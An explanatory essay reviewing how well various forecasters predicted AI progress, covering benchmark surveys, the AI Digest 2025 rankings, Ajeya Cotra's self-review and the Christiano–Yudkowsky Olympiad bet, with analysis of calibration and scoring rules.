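Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine-learning security, put about 30 questions about AI to readers of his website in November 2024. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that people with confident opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong. They also tend to avoid refutable claims, saying for example that AI can never reason but not naming a task it will fail. About half of his questions asked for a probability and the rest for a 90% interval. They looked ahead to 2027 and 2030, and included whether people would be able to buy a robot that does the laundry, what the leading AI laboratories would be worth and how many mathematical theorems AI would solve. Carlini offered to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts.

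His respondents were volunteers who read his website, so they don't represent AI researchers or the public. (The AI Digest's 2025 survey also relied on volunteers, 421 of them, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.)

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found a fault in the answers in February 2025, before any of them could be graded. One question asked what share of the human participants in a well-known programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. The respondents' ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever it turned out to be.

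Suppose ten people give 90% intervals for the share of participants the system will beat. Three say 50% to 70%, two say 75% to 90%, four say 92% to 99%, and one says 0% to 100%. If the answer is 60%, four of them are right. If it is 80%, three are right, and if it is 95%, five are right. At most five can be right, although about nine of ten 90% intervals should contain the answer. The ranges therefore have, on average, at most a 50% chance of containing the answer, whatever the true probabilities of the results.

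Calibrated people can occasionally give ranges so scattered that no more than half can be right, because they know different things. Some of Carlini's respondents may have answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, which Carlini thought would probably beat more than 90% of participants. But this can't happen often. Suppose that no more than half of the ranges can be right on a share x of the questions, and that all of them are right on the rest. Average coverage is then at most 0.5x + (1 − x), which reaches 90% only if x is one fifth or less. One question with scattered ranges therefore proves little about the group. Carlini's evidence is stronger because he reports the same overconfidence on all the questions, though they are not independent.

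The argument doesn't show which people are overconfident. The person who gave a range of 0% to 100% certainly isn't, at least on that question, and one of the four who gave 92% to 99% may have excellent reasons. Judging any of them requires comparing that person's ranges with the answers, and none of the forecast dates has arrived yet.

Agreement among the respondents would not have shown that they were well calibrated either. They could all have given the same narrow range and all missed the true value. In an earlier contest, paid forecasters had already missed badly in this way.

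### The MATH benchmark in 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had 60 to 70 participants and one $5,000 prize pool covering all four years.

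The benchmark that became famous, MATH, is a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. The best AI system in 2021 scored 6.9%.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
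| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

Two of the four 90 per cent intervals contained the actual result. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about one time in 20 if the questions were independent, but MATH and MMLU were not. Better language models raised both scores, so the two misses are closer to one large mistake than to two separate ones.

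On MATH, the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, and the result was 30 points higher. A 90% interval ending at 20% would have drawn a penalty of about 600, compared with 100 for an interval from 0% to 100%. The blog's term for the participants, "superforecasters", is too generous because anyone could sign up.

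Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The answer to a question about a record can depend heavily on the date of one publication. That doesn't excuse the forecasters, whose central forecasts from 2021 were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. If Google had published a day later, their first large miss would have come the following year.

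Some of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. The prizes were also small, at about $20 per person per question. Steinhardt considered both explanations and still thought the progress had been surprising. He had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who used a tool with no such limit. The MATH result of June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, meaning they had given only about a one in four chance of a higher score in that year.

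Steinhardt had expected less progress than the crowd. In 2021 he called its forecast of 52% for 2025 a big surprise and wondered how anyone had arrived at it. A year later he admitted that he would have done worse than the paid forecasters. He guessed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, but hardly any of them had recorded a numerical forecast that could be used to check this.

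### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), he describes a one-hour exercise in which his research group forecast each benchmark in several ways. For MATH, they assumed that progress would continue at 60% of its recent rate, which gave 71% by June 2023. They also listed possible improvements to Minerva and estimated what each would add, which again gave 71%. They put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%, based on how often laboratories had published new models. Steinhardt raised the median to 73% because the Metaculus community forecast was 74%. His 10th percentile was 55% and his 90th was 90%, so even this 80% interval was 35 points wide.

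Steinhardt's median for MMLU was 82%, while Hypermind's was 72.5%. He argued that Hypermind's figure was too low even without any new invention. DeepMind's Chinchilla had the best overall score, 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which made up 19 of the 57. A single system with both strengths would score 6.7 points more than Chinchilla overall (20.1 × 19/57), or 74.2%.

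The results were 69.6% on MATH, the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) judged that he and the Metaculus crowd had both been well calibrated, with Metaculus slightly ahead. Hypermind's forecasters did better than he did on MATH, where their narrower distribution contained the answer. Their MMLU forecast missed by a wide margin for the second year running, even though they had an extra month of information.

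A calibrated forecaster often gets two results near the middle of two distributions, and an underconfident one gets them even more often. Steinhardt acknowledges that two results are few, so he also checked his reasoning. He had named most of the sources of progress on MATH but had forgotten that new models would train on more data as well as being larger. The improvement he had rated highest, a better way of choosing among many generated answers, did appear and added about ten points. It didn't count because the system had trained on data that the rules excluded. Without that rule, the result would have been close to 80%, clearly above his median.

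Another dispute, over whether systems could use tools, shows how much a question's wording matters. Soon after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a system that could write and run programs. One reader saw nothing in the question's text to exclude it, while another pointed to a comment from early 2022 that ruled out calculators. The gap between 69.6% and 84.3% is wider than many people's intervals. Steinhardt had also named himself the judge of unclear cases on MATH while forecasting the result, which he called a bit sketchy.

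Steinhardt drew a more hopeful conclusion about experts than he had in 2022. The poor predictions he remembered came from hallway conversations, and researchers seemed to do better when they had to give numbers. His evidence was a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, in which AI specialists and superforecasters predicted MATH scores for 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%, a level AI systems passed by June 2023. Some of them had probably not taken Minerva into account. The specialists' median prediction was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%.

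*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review of the tournament, confirms that both groups expected too little of language models and that the superforecasters were further off. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users what the record would be at the start of 2025. It was 94.8%, almost exactly the specialists' upper limit, which supports Steinhardt's suspicion that even they had left too little room for fast progress. Steinhardt's own upper limit for 2024, which he likewise gave a 5% chance of being exceeded, was 97.5%. He credited the difference to practice, since most novices don't realise how wide such intervals have to be.

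In March 2025, the middle half of the community's distribution on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* ran only from 94.7% to 98.8% for the final date. The question closed on 29 June 2025, and Metaculus had still not resolved it that October. The result will hardly change how the forecasters of 2021 are judged, because their range for 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%.

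### Eli Lifland's retrospective

Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the leaderboard of the forecasting site INFER, took part in the Hypermind contest and reviewed his whole forecasting record in 2022. He had expected even less progress on MATH than the crowd did, but he still finished 70th of 146 in the first year, slightly above the middle, because nearly everyone else had missed badly too. A forecaster's rank depends on how others did, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the forecaster was.

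On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, his Brier score over 139 questions was 0.115 (after conversion from the 0 to 2 scale), better than the median of about 0.15 for other users, though he had sometimes picked questions where the crowd seemed very wrong. On Metaculus, nearly all of his yes-or-no predictions below 5% or above 95% came out right, but on questions with a numerical answer, too many results fell at the far ends of his distributions. He was well calibrated about events but overconfident about quantities, so a good record on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on the other.

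Lifland partly blamed Hypermind's limit on width for the MMLU miss, but not for MATH. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. He decided that he had underestimated how many easy improvements remained after the language model GPT-3 drew researchers into the field. He had also given too little weight to earlier language benchmarks, on which scores often rose quickly after publication. AI systems matched human performance on one of them, SuperGLUE, in about 18 months. When a reader proposed that people should now expect everything in AI to arrive sooner, Lifland warned against inferring too much from so few results and cited the earlier Metaculus analysis, which had found a weak tendency in the opposite direction.

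He suggested correcting his narrow distributions by adding a second, very wide one with a small weight, to allow for causes that the forecaster hasn't thought of. On the MATH question, for example, a forecaster in 2021 might have been sure that the score would be between 7% and 20%. Moving a tenth of the probability to an even spread from 7% to 100% would have raised the top of the 90% interval from just under 20% to about 53%, enough to include the actual 50.3%. Moving only a twentieth would have left the top just under 20%, because the chance of a higher score would have been about 4%, less than the 5% that the interval leaves out above its top. The interval would still have missed by as much, but the full distribution would have given the actual result some probability.

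## The 2025 AI Digest survey and its ranking of individuals

In late 2024 Lifland helped organise a survey with a much shorter horizon than the Hypermind contest. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that 421 people remained after they filtered the entries. Every question concerned the end of 2025, so a year later the organisers could grade almost all the answers and publish a ranking of the respondents.

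Most of these volunteers were followers of the Digest. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 machines would probably do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

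### The median forecasts and the outcomes

Five of the eleven questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Four were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, one was about company revenue, and one was about public concern.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 equals an expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
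| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI reports at least medium risk in cybersecurity | low | 60% chance | yes |
| OpenAI reports at least medium risk in model autonomy | low | 65% chance | yes |
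| OpenAI reports high risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | medium | 30% chance | yes |
| OpenAI reports high risk in persuasion | medium | 40% chance | void |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

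The median forecaster did far better on benchmarks than Hypermind's crowd did on MATH in 2022. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because it combines low forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 with higher ones made afterwards. The one large miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters left and found two likely causes. Some forecasters judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend, and others expected companies to withhold hacking scores that would draw scrutiny.

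The median probabilities for the three risk levels that resolved have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. The question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats accounts for most of that score. A model met OpenAI's definition of high risk if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or give people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat. Many forecasters argued, probably correctly, that models would not manage the first, but they were wrong to doubt the second as well.

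Entrants could add 80% intervals, and about a third did. According to a count based on Epoch AI's figures, 77% of these 906 intervals contained the answer, which is close to the target and much better than Carlini's respondents seem likely to achieve. Coverage ranged from 87% on SWE-bench Verified to 58% on revenue. But all 906 intervals concern the same seven outcomes, so another surprise as large as the one on revenue would have lowered overall coverage by several percentage points.

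### What a place in the ranking is worth

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a leaderboard of 413 people, with separate rankings for the 138 who answered before o3 and the 275 who answered after it. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, so he kept his own entry anonymous. Epoch AI reports scores from about −6 to 2 but doesn't state the formula. Its group averages are close to zero, which suggests that the score compares each person with the other respondents.

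Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be measured against one another. But a ranking can hide large errors, as Lifland's place in the Hypermind contest showed. Someone who forecast $16 billion of revenue missed by nearly half, yet lost little ground to other forecasters.

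The ranking covers at most ten questions, since one was void. The answers were also not independent. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to most of the others. Eight of the ten outcomes were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly.

Correlation between questions makes a high rank weaker evidence of skill, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes that skill varies between entrants a third as much as luck varies on a single question. If the ten questions were independent, the person who came third of 413 would have more than a 75% chance of being in the most skilled tenth. If luck on any two questions has a correlation of 0.3, the ten carry less information than three independent ones. The chance then falls to slightly under 50%, and there is about an 8% chance that the person is less skilled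 than average. These inputs are guesses, but no plausible ones would make third place a reliable sign of more skill than thirtieth. Entrants could also skip questions (317 answered the one on revenue and 380 the one on RE-Bench), so the ranking compares people who did not all answer the same questions.

The ranks of people known to be interested in forecasting are better evidence that the ranking measures some skill. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 10th, 16th and 41st, all within the top tenth. If ranks were random, three people chosen in advance would all finish in the top tenth one time in a thousand. The actual result is less unlikely than that, because colleagues share opinions and these were the staff who had agreed to publish their names.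 Their errors do look related, since all three gained on Cybench, where progress beat the median forecast, and each did worst on a benchmark where he had expected too much progress.

### Ajeya Cotra's review of her own entry

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third, though she described several errors in her review on Planned Obsolescence. She had entered on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, and had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She thought she had done fine on OpenAI's risk levels but had expected somewhat too much public concern. She had forecast revenue of about $17 billion and wrote that she had "completely bombed" that question.

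She could do badly on this question and still place third because her forecast of $17 billion was slightly better than the median of $16 billion. Her rank doesn't show that she missed the year's largest surprise, and someone who read only her review might not realise that almost everyone else missed it too.

Cotra also looked for the cause of the error. She had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, when it asked for annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by 12. Total revenue was close to $17 billion, so she could have claimed that her forecast was right for the question she thought she was answering. She rejected that excuse because she remembered that she must have reached her figure by multiplying the organisers' starting value, which was already annualised. She thought a low starting value was a better explanation.

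In January 2026 she published new forecasts with a median and, for most quantities, a 20th and an 80th percentile. Her median for combined annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion that extends much further above the median than below it. She described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her 2025 figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. Scorers will have to use the stated median, although her reasoning implies a higher one.

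She replaced another of the new forecasts within two months. METR, the AI testing organisation where Cotra now works, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In January the record was just under five hours, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by December, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The correction is useful to readers, but a fair score for the January forecast has to use the January numbers, because the later guess drew on evidence that nobody had in January.

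Cotra had also listed ten tasks that AI might complete by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. She graded them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. Of the easier five, she counted two as done (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the year's mathematical olympiad) and one, making a simple visual novel, as probably done. Planning a child's birthday party was unclear, partly because the two models' assessments differed. Of the harder five, only writing a publishable mathematics paper might have been done. AI systems had proved new results, but readers objected that the systems could not yet explain those results well enough to write the paper.

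She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes alone hardly supports this. Her probabilities implied about three by mid-August if AI achieved such tasks at a steady rate through the year, and she had found three or four. Her conclusion rests more on how decisively AI had passed some thresholds, especially in mathematics. Her list, like Brooks's, changed slightly when it was restated. The August post quotes the forecast about the card game Slay the Spire 2 with a comparison to a top player who has practised for 50 hours, while the January version gives no number of hours. AI agents were still far below either standard, so the difference did not affect the verdict.

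### Short and long timelines

Epoch AI compared entrants who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the first group scored an average of −0.014 and the second +0.059. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about two times in five, so the data don't show that either group did better.

The people with shorter timelines expected faster progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, which helped their scores on Cybench but hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. Timelines also depend on what people think a benchmark score means. Two people can agree on next year's FrontierMath result and still disagree by 20 years about when machines will replace mathematicians. Epoch AI names the interpretation of benchmark scores as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that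 human-level AI is several decades away.

For the same reason, the survey is weak evidence that human-level AI will arrive in 2030. The AI Futures Project noted that the entrants' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But entrants with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would also put the world on track for their dates. The comparison also included few committed sceptics, as only one entrant in ten expected human-level AI after 2040.

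### When the source of an answer changes

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it revised its risk framework in April 2025, so the organisers voided the survey's question about it. This was the fairest choice, because although the literal answer was "no", since OpenAI never reported a high score, scoring it that way would have rewarded low forecasts for an administrative decision unrelated to how persuasive the models were.

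The same revision replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats with one for biological and chemical capabilities. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that they would not be able to resolve this question either, yet Epoch AI's later table lists it as "yes". Using the new category is defensible because it is a close successor, but deciding to use it in April, before anyone knew the answer, would have been fairer. The median forecaster's Brier score on the risk levels is 0.258 with the question included and 0.141 without it. Publishing both scores is the fairest remedy when an organiser reverses such a decision late.

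The starting value shown for revenue, $4.7 billion, was out of date. It used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the value shown. Applying that multiple to the correct value gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure may explain two fifths of the gap between the median forecast and the outcome of $30.4 billion. The organisers were right to leave the scores alone, because the outcome was not in doubt, everyone saw the same starting value, and re-scoring would mean inventing answers that people never gave. Cybench had a similar fault, since the organisers showed a record of 35% without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. In both cases the ranking can stand, but the organisers are partly responsible for the size of the crowd's error.

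Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about six points to nearly 13. Re-scoring is fairest here, because the question asked for the best result by the end of the year and the corrected figure is a better answer to it. An organiser should set a final date for such corrections, or the ranking could keep changing indefinitely. The benchmark also changed during the year, when a July update altered most of its tasks. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review of a different forecast, shows how easily graders can make mistakes. It first used scores from a successor called OSWorld-Verified where the forecast had meant the original, and then had to add a higher score that it had missed.

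The extent of the faults in SWE-bench Verified became clearer after the question had closed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, less than the median forecast of 88%. Epoch AI had doubted that faults were holding scores near 80%, partly because earlier analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. The audit weakens the case for that doubt. However, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so some of the faulty tests must accept some solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen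 some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

Keeping the SWE-bench result in the ranking is fairest. The question was about the reported score, and the tests were already faulty when people made their forecasts. Dropping the question now would erase a loss for those who expected the fastest progress, and rescoring with repaired tests would answer a different question. But the result no longer supports the claim that those people overestimated how well AI would write software.

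The data for other benchmarks had smaller gaps. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the seven tasks in the question, and the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no score, so the best result may have been higher. The Cybench figure comes from 39 of the 40 tasks, and the missing task could change it by at most two points.

### The 2026 edition

The second edition closed on 25 January 2026 and will resolve after the end of the year. Its questions again cover benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and now also AI's effect on how fast programmers work. Lifland is again the judge, and the rules address several of the problems from 2025.

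Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has copied some of the questions. For *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the judge will fit a line through a year of record-setting models, so one noisy measurement matters less. He will switch to a new set of tasks if METR publishes a comparable one, may adjust scores if models have trained on the test material, and may include models that METR evaluates after the deadline. For *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, he may adjust or void the result if Epoch AI changes the meaning of its index, which combines many benchmarks. *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* lists the acceptable poll wordings and is void if no comparable poll appears in the last six months of the year.

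These rules would have settled the persuasion question in advance and let the judge wait for late RE-Bench scores. They also leave much to his discretion, including what counts as comparable.

Early results are provisional. One Manifold trader calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the models released up to Claude Opus 4.6. In March the market gave a 17% or 18% chance to each of four ranges: under 3 months, 3 to 3.5, 3.5 to 4, and 4 to 4.5. By then METR's tasks were almost too easy to give a precise estimate. Its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

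The speed-up of programmers' work is even harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates that AI doubles the speed of coding, but the evidence it cites ranges from a factor of 1.04 in a METR study to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. A forecaster's score on this question could depend more on which of these sources the judge trusts than on what happens during the year.

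## Forecasts of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The AI Digest survey compared hundreds of people on ten questions about one year. Several well-known forecasters can also be compared on a single event, AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because they gave it a probability years before it happened.

The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students work on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Human experts mark each written proof from 0 to 7. About the top 8% of contestants get gold, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The organisers certified Google's result. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top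 AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not entered the contest but had tested its model on the same problems, and that it published its result first.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, were arguing online about whether AI progress will be sudden, and they looked for something to bet on. Metaculus users then gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%, but raised his estimate to 8% after checking ten past contests and finding that four solved problems had been enough for gold more often than he had thought.

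In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky, with credibility as the stake. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and offered a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

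The Metaculus question required the developers to publish the AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky noticed this after naming his figure and dropped the requirement, so he had doubled a probability for a harder event than the one he finally forecast. Metaculus users may also have overlooked the requirement. The medals of July 2025 settled his bet but not Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which was still open that September with an estimate of August 2026. The 2023 terms of the bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* were similar but left out the open-source requirement, so the bettor could count a closed model as a win.

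The deadline was also unclear, since Yudkowsky had said "by end of 2025" while Christiano meant before the 2025 contest. Shortly before that contest, Christiano posted a note on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* explaining how he would judge the bet. He would give no partial credit, and nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. If a company marked its own answers, as OpenAI soon did, he would accept its marking as long as it looked defensible. He added that he would have said 10% for the later deadline. The July result met both deadlines, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

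### Scoring the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose MATH forecasts Steinhardt cited, from June to October 2022. Participants also forecast the year in which an AI would win gold at the Olympiad. The institute calculated that superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to the outcome that occurred in July 2025, and that domain experts had given it 8.6%.

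The table scores these forecasts alongside two from the public discussion of the bet.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Probability of gold | Squared gap | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | by October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.846 | −2.53 |
| Domain experts in the tournament | by October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 |
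| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 0.706 | −1.83 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | after the post of February 2022 | 30% | 0.490 | −1.20 |
| Traders on Manifold | shortly before the 2025 contest | 45% | 0.303 | −0.80 |

Both scoring rules rank the forecasters in the same order, as every strictly proper rule does when there is only one yes-or-no question, but they differ on which gap is larger. Under the Brier score, Christiano trails Yudkowsky by 0.141 and the superforecasters trail Christiano by 0.108. Under the log score, those gaps are 0.69 and 1.25.

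This is because the gap between two forecasts' Brier scores depends mainly on how many percentage points separate them, while the gap between their log scores depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Yudkowsky was eight points above Christiano, who was less than six points above the superforecasters. But Christiano's probability was 3.5 times the superforecasters', while Yudkowsky's was only twice Christiano's.

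The reader who said 30% made the best of the early forecasts. When asked why, the reader said it was just an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. One good score isn't enough to distinguish that kind of intuition from a lucky guess.

The Manifold traders' 45% isn't comparable with the earlier figures, because they had three more years of evidence than the other forecasters, including a silver-standard result from Google DeepMind in 2024. The same market had stood at 58% soon after it opened, until one trader pushed it down to 40%. The early high price may not reflect foresight, because that trader complained that the bet would tie up play money for years, which gives people little reason to correct a wrong price.

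### What a factor of two is worth

An outcome favours one forecast over another by the ratio of their probabilities for it, which here is 16% to 8%, or a factor of two. A coin toss that comes up heads favours a two-headed coin over a fair one by the same factor, and nobody would be sure which coin it was after one toss. Someone who had thought the two men's probabilities equally likely to be the right one should now think it two-thirds likely that Yudkowsky's was.

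If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, a factor of only 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano expressed the stakes in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit if none did.

Even a factor of two is too generous as a measure of who is the better forecaster in general. Christiano first wrote that anyone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. He withdrew this after a reader objected that neither of them had spent much effort on the question. Suppose that the better forecaster of the two would have the better number on such a question only 60% of the time. The factor then falls to

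(0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 8) / (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 16) = 12.8 / 11.2 ≈ 1.14

Christiano raised his forecast from 4% to 8% after looking through old contest papers. Because the event did happen, this improved his log score by exactly as much as Yudkowsky's whole lead over him. He later remarked that the revision wasn't really about AI forecasting, because he had seen no new AI progress that week and had only overestimated how hard the contest was.

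He also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His odds would go from 1:3 to 2:3, again a factor of two. He was in effect treating an early gold medal as twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't.

The medal was less informative than he could have foreseen, because that year's problems were unusual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares contests using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 five were easy to medium and one was extremely hard, and only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems at or below that medium level. Both companies' models solved the five and failed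 on the sixth. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems, including one harder than any of those five. If the 2025 contest had included the usual two hard problems, the models might have solved only four, and the bet would have depended on that year's threshold for gold.

Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, so he was more confident about the hardest problem than about the medal. Under his rule the hardest problem of 2025 was the sixth, in combinatorics, and both models failed on it. He had also expected that a gold medal, if one came, would probably go to a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year with a low threshold, but general-purpose language models won it. His Brier and log scores don't show that his reasoning was partly right about what machines would find hard but wrong about which machines would succeed.

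### Why one event does not refute a 2.3% forecast

Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. If a forecaster correctly gives a 2.3% chance to each of 38 unrelated events, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of them happens. An event that happens will get more attention than the ones that don't. An observer who picks out the Olympiad forecast after the medal therefore has to ask how many other unlikely events the same people correctly dismissed.

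Willison (2025) quotes a statement from OpenAI that the result, achieved with recently developed techniques, surprised even many of its own researchers. If people that close to the work did not expect it in the month it happened, giving it a low probability in 2022 was not obviously unreasonable.

The medal is still evidence against the superforecasters' probability. It favours Yudkowsky's probability over theirs by a factor of 7, and over the domain experts' by a factor of 3.7. Someone who had considered the superforecasters' probability nine times as credible as Yudkowsky's should still slightly prefer it after the medal, at odds of 9 to 7.

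The 2.3% is also less exact than it looks. On a similar question about the date of advanced AI, participants gave their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, according to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute. If the Olympiad question worked the same way, 2.3% is below the lowest percentile a typical participant gave, and the figure depends on how the institute filled in the rest of the curve. A method that produced 4% would improve the logarithm from −3.77 to −3.22 without any forecaster changing their mind.

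### The tournament's other results

A better argument against the superforecasters is that they underestimated AI on other questions too. In September 2025 the institute published a study of the tournament's accuracy, covering 169 participants and the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results, including one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

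| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give evidence favouring the domain experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If that alone decided the results, the four together would be little more evidence than one, and the factor would be closer to 4. How badly the superforecasters did also depends on how closely the results were linked. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur. However closely the results were linked, the chance could not have been more than 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities.

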